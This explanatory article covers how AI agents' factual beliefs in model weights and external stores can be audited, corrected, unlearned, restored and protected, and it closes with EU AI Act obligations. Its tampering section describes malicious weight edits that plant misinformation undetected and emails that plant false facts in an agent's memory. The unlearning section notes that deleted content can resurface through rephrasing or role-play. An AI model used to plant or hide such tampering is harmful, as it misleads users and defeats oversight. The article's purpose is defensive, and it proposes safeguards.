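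LLMpedia recovers what a model writes when someone asks for an encyclopedia article, which may differ from what it assumes while drafting a letter. It also misses a lot. Each article is a single attempt, and Saeed and Razniewski warn that a fact's absence doesn't show that the model lacks it. Only 7.3% of subjects turned up in all three encyclopedias, so a missing page on Harrow Foods would be weak evidence that the model knows nothing about it. Some pages may also describe things that don't exist.

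The supplier could use the method on a smaller scale and choose the subjects itself. It could switch off search, ask the agent's model who runs each of its ten thousand customers, and compare the answers with the address book. At 500 tokens per answer, the check would cost about $2.50 at GPT-6 Luna's output price. Wherever the model confidently named someone other than the person in the address book, staff would have found a rival belief like "Lind" and could require a search before any letter to that customer. The check also works on closed models, but it would miss assumptions that nobody thought to ask about, such as the one about email.

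OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, searches the training data for word-for-word matches with parts of a model's answer and displays the documents that contain them. For an answer naming Lind, it might find a news report from two years ago, which would suggest why the answer is out of date. It can't find a source that states the same fact in different words. A match also doesn't show whether the document taught the model the fact, just as a citation can support an answer without having caused it. And the method needs the full training text, which few developers release.

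Probes read the model's internal vectors directly. A probe like the one Slocum and colleagues used might still classify "Lind runs Harrow Foods" as true just after the supplier's agent had answered "Reyes". But a probe can classify only the statements someone gives it, and, as with the implanted facts, it may be detecting a statement's style instead of its truth. Customers of closed models can't run probes because they have no access to the vectors.

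## Who can change, delete or restore what an agent believes?

Suppose the supplier's staff question their agent's model with search switched off and find that it wrongly gives Lind as Harrow's chief executive. It can also reproduce Lind's home address, which a news site once published by mistake. Staff then find the same name and address in their own files. They need to correct the chief executive's name and delete the address in both the weights and the store.

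### Correcting the name

| | External store | Weights of an open model | Weights of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can correct it | Anyone with write access | Whoever controls the file of weights | The developer |
| What record remains | Old and new entries, date, author and source, if the software keeps a history | A new file, plus any notes staff keep | A new model version |
| What to test | Whether the agent finds and uses the new entry | The new answer and everything else the agent does | The supplier's own questions, on both versions |
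| How to undo it | Restore the old entry | Restore the old file | Switch back while the developer still offers the old version |

The store does better in every row, but how well it records changes depends on the software. If the address book is a spreadsheet and someone types "Reyes" over "Lind", nothing shows who made the change, when, or on what evidence. A useful record includes both the day Reyes took over and the day somebody entered the fact, because the auditor may ask what the agent could have known on 4 March. Staff who edit or retrain a model have to keep such a record separately.

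Agents that share a store also share its mistakes, so a wrong correction spreads as fast as a right one.

### Deleting the address from the store

Deleting a fact is harder than correcting it because deletion fails if even one copy survives. Lind's address may be in the address book, a contract, an email signature, the agent's notes, the search index and last month's backup. Even if staff find all of these, another fact can reveal the address. For example, Lind might run a small consultancy registered at the same house.

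Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, measured how often a deleted fact comes back, and by which route. They used an LMLM with 382 million weights, one of the models that Zhao and colleagues trained to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. Raeesi and Roed tested each fact under three conditions: with the fact in the database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the lookup switched off. For each fact f, they defined

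L(f) = 1 if the model gives the deleted answer with the lookup off, and 0 otherwise

R(f) = 1 if it gives the answer with the lookup on but not with it off, and 0 otherwise

The average of L is the share of deleted answers that the model can still produce from its weights, and the average of R is the share that the model recovers through other entries. The audit covered 2,038 facts in six wordings each, or 12,228 tests. Some facts came from the database released with the model, and the rest came from twelve small databases that Raeesi and Roed built about countries, politicians and sports.

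Before each test, they removed every entry that stated the same fact, including versions under other names. "After deletion" in the table counts answers from either route.

| Database | What it holds | Right before deletion | Right after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Facts from the model's own database | 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | Each fact once | 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Each fact under alternative names only | 33% | 6.2% |
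| Collision | Also similar facts with different answers | 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Also different facts with the same answer | 33% | 13.6% |

The weights supplied the deleted answer in only 0.11% of tests, or about 13 times. Nearly all the deleted answers that the model still gave came from other entries. In one Noise database, the researchers deleted the fact that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C. The model then found an entry giving the seat of the US government and answered correctly from that. Lind's consultancy would reveal the address in the same way.

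The Noise average understates how many deleted answers can come back, because it includes the politicians database, where the model answered almost nothing correctly even before the deletions and so had nothing to recover. On the countries database, between 23% and 46% of deleted answers came back, depending on the wording. The model's average score there (with partial credit for overlapping words) fell only from 0.58 to 0.36, so more than half of what it could answer before deletion survived.

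The 0.7% figure for the released database may also be too optimistic. Raeesi and Roed leave testing with all 54.6 million of its facts to later work, and there are more ways for an answer to return in a larger database.

The 0.11% figure for the weights also needs careful interpretation. Zhao and colleagues found that an LMLM of this size could still complete many factual statements without its database, which is hard to reconcile with so low a figure. The tests differ, and in the audit's own example the switched-off lookup returned the word "unknown", which probably made the model less likely to produce an answer. The audit therefore shows that this model rarely states a deleted fact, but not that the fact is gone from its weights. The model is also far smaller than those that run commercial agents.

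Deletion can also make the model give a wrong answer instead of none. The software returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. In another example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the US capital, the lookup returned the country's largest city and the model answered New York. If staff deleted the entry for Harrow's chief executive and the search returned its finance director, the agent might write to the finance director instead. Here the search should report that it found nothing when no entry is similar enough.

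Raeesi and Roed suggest two repairs. One is to store a fact once and make every alternative name point to that entry, so that deleting the entry removes the fact under every name. The other is to delete everything sufficiently similar to the unwanted entry, which would catch more copies but might also remove Harrow's own address. For an address, staff could search the whole store for the street name, which would also find the consultancy.

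### Deleting the address from the weights

The only thorough way to remove a document's influence from a model is to train a new model without that document. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so no developer will retrain a model just to remove one address. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted content.

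As of August 2026, passing the standard unlearning tests is weak evidence that the content is gone. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) explains that a model may pass and still reveal the content when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. The supplier might ask for Lind's home address, get a refusal, and not discover that the model would still include the address in a draft letter.

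Later training can bring the content back as well. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on a few of the forgotten examples can restore the rest. It cites 2024 experiments by Deeb and Roger with recovery rates above 88%, which suggest that the methods of that time mostly hid knowledge instead of removing it. Newer methods try to resist such recovery, but a supplier that makes a model unlearn an address and then updates the model every month should still repeat the deletion test after each update.

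Unlearning can also remove too much. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that common tests check knowledge far from the deleted content and miss damage to closely related knowledge, even when MMLU scores stay high. After unlearning Lind's address, the model might no longer give the correct location of Harrow's head office.

Knowledge editing is no substitute, because an edit doesn't erase the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask to switch off the part of the edited weights that many different edits depend on. It reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of others. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them. If staff edited in a false address for Lind, someone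 could probably still recover the real one.

A customer of a closed model can't attempt any of this. The customer can ask the developer for help or add a filter that blocks the address in the agent's output, though the filter then has to recognise the address.

### Undoing a change

Suppose a colleague misreads an email and replaces "Reyes" with "Rees". If the store keeps a history of each entry, staff can restore that one entry. If it keeps only daily copies of the whole store, they must either leave the error in place until they find the right value or restore the last good copy and lose every other change made since.

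A saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, works like a daily copy of the whole store. Restoring it brings back the earlier model exactly, including whatever was out of date in it. To keep the good updates made since the checkpoint, staff have to apply them again without the bad one. If each update is a separate set of LoRA matrices, staff can remove just the bad one.

Restoring an old copy can also undo a deletion, because a backup or checkpoint from before the deletion still contains Lind's address. The supplier needs to keep a list of deletions and repeat them after every restoration. The list should identify entries by number so that it doesn't become another copy of the address.

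Restoring an entry does not recall letters the agent has already sent. If it has already written to "Rees", staff need the log to find which tasks used the bad entry.

A company that downloads an open model from a third party might suspect that someone has edited it but have no clean checkpoint to compare it with or restore. Researchers have therefore tried to find and reverse edits using only the edited weights.

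*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to identify an edit's inserted answer without asking the model about the fact. The method relies on the idea that an edit makes the new answer unusually prominent in the edited matrix. With each of 600 edited matrices in place, the researchers trained the rest of the model to produce the inserted answer. On new edits made with ROME or a close variant, the trained model produced the inserted answer 88–99% of the time, depending on which model was used. For AlphaEdit, whose changes are less pronounced, it succeeded only 2–3% of the time.

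To reverse an edit, they split the matrix into a sum of simpler ones, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of one term, and u and v are vectors. The researchers dropped the first k terms, where they expected to find most of the edit. Removing 15 terms from Llama 3 8B after a ROME edit restored its original next token in 80% of cases. The rate was 94% for GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, but only 63% for Qwen2.5 7B. With MEMIT edits on the Qwen model, the best rate was 55%.

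Those figures make reversal look easier than it would be in practice. They are for the best of many values of k, which the researchers found by comparing the answers with the original model's. The company in this situation doesn't have the original model. Matching one token is also a loose test. In one example, the original model wrote that Tim Tebow plays "for the New York Mets" and the repaired model wrote "for the New York Jets". Both begin with "for", so the next-token test would count them as the same. But the repair did no visible damage to Llama 3 8B's general ability, since its scores on six language tasks stayed about level.

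Dropping whole terms removes good edits along with bad ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reverse only chosen edits. It shrinks individual numbers inside the strongest u and v vectors, and learns which ones to shrink from questions about the unwanted facts. The researchers made 100 edits to Llama 3 8B and tried to reverse 50. Across four editors and two sets of facts, the next token matched the original model's for 41–76% of the facts they tried to reverse, up from 3–30% before the repair. It stayed the same for 49–87% of the others.

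Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler repair, using AlphaEdit to push the 50 facts back towards an estimate of their old answers. It worked about as well as the new method. On CounterFact, it had similar success on the reversed facts and kept 77–91% of the other edits, against 55–84% for the new method. On ZsRE, the new method usually kept more. Both methods require someone to identify the wrong facts first, and the supplier could lose good corrections with either. A saved checkpoint and a list of past edits would be far more dependable.

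### Tampering

An attacker who can write to the supplier's store can change what its agents believe immediately with a single entry. A document planted in training data has no effect until the next training run, and in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, false facts usually took hold only after thousands of documents. But once a falsehood is in the weights, deleting the documents doesn't remove it. Staff who find a false entry in a store can delete it the same day, then look for notes the agent has derived from it.

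Someone with access to the file of weights can edit the model directly, without changing the training data. General tests are unlikely to reveal the edit. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) inserted misinformation into a Llama 3 8B model with ROME, and none of the model's scores on four general tests fell by more than 1.3 points. The paper also trained a classifier that could detect such edits, but found them hard to reverse without the original weights. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025) notes that these classifiers need a list of facts to check, so they are of little use to someone who doesn't know what an attacker changed. A supplier with a clean copy can detect a change by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from each file, but these don't show which belief was changed.

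Four ordinary safeguards help protect a store:

- **Permissions** limit who can change which entries. The sales team might add meeting notes but have no right to change bank details.
- **Signed entries** carry a code that only the author's key can produce and that no longer fits if anyone alters the text. A signature shows who wrote the entry and that it is intact. It doesn't show that the entry is true.
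- **Review** requires a second person to approve a change before agents can use it. That is too slow for every note but reasonable for payment details.
- **Logs** record each change, and they work best when the people who can edit the store can't edit the log.

The agent needs permissions too, because it writes its own notes. An outsider with no access to the store can still change it by sending an email claiming that Rees now runs Harrow, if the agent saves the claim as a fact. The supplier could keep the agent's notes apart from approved records, label each with the document it came from, and forbid the agent from acting on a new recipient or bank account until a person has confirmed it.

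### Testing after a change to the store

Developers usually test a new model before customers can use it, but a new entry in an address book often goes untested, even though it can change what an agent does just as much. An office may make dozens of such changes a day, and each looks too small to test. Together, over a few months, they can alter more of the agent's behaviour than a new model would.

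Staff can match the size of the test to the size of the change. After correcting one name, they could run the five Harrow checks (direct answer, paraphrase, implied answer, January's answer and the action itself) and ask a few questions about customers with similar names. After importing a thousand documents or changing how the search ranks results, they should ask more questions. Five hundred questions with 2,000 retrieved tokens each would cost about ten cents at GPT-6 Luna's input price, not counting the cost of writing and checking the answers. Staff can run these tests on a copy of the store, with the email tool switched off, and move the change to the live store only if the answers are correct.

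A deletion needs the opposite test, which the agent passes if it can't answer. As in the audit, staff can ask for Lind's address with search on and then off. If the address appears only with search on, a copy or a clue remains in the store. If it appears with search off, the weights hold it, and cleaning the files won't remove it.

### What the law requires

EU law regulates large changes to a model's weights closely and small ones hardly at all. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider must document the model and publish a summary of its training content, among other duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines explains that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties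 then cover only the modification, including the new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026.

The supplier is far below that limit. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²² operations, so the limit is a third of that, 3.2 × 10²². Continued pretraining on 6 billion tokens takes 2.9 × 10²⁰, less than 1% of the limit. If the supplier can't find out or estimate the original figure, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives a substitute limit for models without systemic risk, a third of 10²³ operations, which is almost the same. Even if regulators added up repeated updates, the supplier would need more than a hundred to reach the limit.

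Compute is a crude measure of what has changed. Freshfields explains that the compute threshold is a proxy for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An edit that makes a model give a false bank account takes about a second of computing, far below the threshold. Correcting a store involves no training, so it can't reach the threshold.

The threshold doesn't apply to the model's original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any later training by that developer is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The developer must keep its documentation up to date throughout that lifecycle, so continued pretraining is still documented, though without a list of the beliefs that changed.

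The Act has separate rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and they apply whether a belief comes from weights or a store. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and any "substantial modification". Article 12 doesn't mention stores by name, but a log that omitted changes to the store could miss the cause of a harmful action.

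These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. An agent that sends contract notices probably falls outside both groups, but one that screens job applicants may fall into the first.

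Once the rules apply, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Six months would be too short for Harrow's auditor, who might ask in December about a notice sent in April.

Deleting data conflicts with keeping logs for longer. European data-protection law gives people a limited right to have their personal data erased, and this "right to be forgotten" was one reason researchers began to work on unlearning. If the log holds the full text of everything the agent retrieved, it still holds Lind's address after staff have deleted it everywhere else. The supplier could log only the number of each retrieved entry, so that deleting the entry leaves no copy of the address in the log. After the deletion, the auditor could still see that the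 agent read entry 4,117 in April, but nobody could show what the entry had contained.
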